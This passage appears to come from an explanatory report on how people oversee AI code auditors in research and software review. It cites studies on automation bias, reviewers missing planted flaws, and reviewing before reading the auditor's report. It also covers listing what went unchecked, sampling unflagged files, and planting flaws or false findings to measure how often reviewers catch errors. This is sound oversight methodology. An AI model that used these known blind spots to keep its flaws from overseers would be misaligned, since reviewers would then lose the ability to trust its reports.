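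Unaided readers probably recognize fewer than half of the flaws in research, however. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. In the study by Queen and colleagues, the four participants without AI found on average less than 1% of the inserted errors. If an unaided reviewer recognized 1% of the flaws, reading all 1,000 files would uncover half a flaw on average, so the reviewer would lose almost nothing by trusting the auditor when it flagged nothing. The ten unflagged flaws would remain, though, and a person's approval would give the impression that someone had checked for them.

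### Changing how people review

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own. This should keep the report from steering their attention, and it gives the team two separate lists of flaws to compare. They didn't test the idea, and it is less convenient for developers. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), which includes a field experiment at a Swedish software company, found that developers generally preferred having the model's review at the start to asking for help as they went along, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

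Reviewers can't read 42,000 lines of an agent's code before opening the audit report, but they can read a few important files first, such as the ones that split the data and compute the score, and write down any concerns. They could also note beforehand which runs and baselines the paper ought to include, since someone reading a list of findings is unlikely to ask what is missing.

Warning people that a model was involved may not make their reviews more thorough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked software engineers' eye movements while they reviewed code. The engineers looked at the code for longer when it was labeled as model-written, but they didn't review it more thoroughly. The label was on the code, not on a report about it, so this is only indirect evidence about audits.

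Links from each finding to the relevant lines and runs make wrong findings easier to reject. In one session of the study by Queen and colleagues, the audit agent supported its finding of a mismatch in numerical precision with both the code and the research records, and the participant included the finding. Links are less useful when the finding is that something is missing. One expert in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* thought an AI comment about a missing check seemed correct, but hadn't read all the code and couldn't be sure the check wasn't elsewhere. For such a finding, the auditor should also list the places it searched.

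Links could make the other error worse because they send the reader to the lines the auditor has already examined, so a report should also state what the auditor did not check. At STAI-X 2026, the reports from Dong and colleagues' agent named the results that remained unverified. This was useful because reviewers closed some requests without a full reproduction. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether people act on such a list.

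An auditor also can't list a gap that it hasn't noticed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The auditor should therefore be given a list of things to check rather than write its own. For the 91% classifier, the list might require the auditor to name the line that creates the test set, every later use of the test set, and the number of runs, and to write "not found" for anything it can't find.

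Reading a random sample of unflagged files in full is the only one of these measures that covers files nobody would otherwise open, but it finds few flaws. In the example with 1,000 files, a reader who recognizes half the flaws in the files they read would find about 0.6 flaws on average in 100 of the 865 unflagged files. More than half the time, they would find none. Random reads are therefore mainly useful for estimating how many flaws remain, and the team can only do that if it knows how many flaws the reader misses.

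A team can measure how often a reviewer catches flaws by planting known errors in the files. Suppose it plants 20 flaws in unflagged files that the reviewer will read, and the reviewer catches 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer also finds one real flaw in a random sample of 100 unflagged files, adjusting for the catch rate gives a best estimate of about 1.7 flaws per 100 files, or 14 among all 865. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single flaw.

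The planted errors are informative only if they are hard enough to find. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to check that the critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same procedure would suit a test of human reviewers, because flaws that the auditor tends to miss show whether people look for problems the report doesn't mention.

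Planting false findings in the report would measure how often reviewers approve findings that are wrong. If a reviewer approves eight of ten invented findings, their approval of the auditor's own findings is weak evidence that those are correct. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer approves too readily or the auditor is accurate.

Both kinds of test take up reviewers' time, and the team must record every planted flaw so that none stays in the research. The results are also specific to the people, code and auditor in the test, so the team would have to repeat the test after changing any of them.
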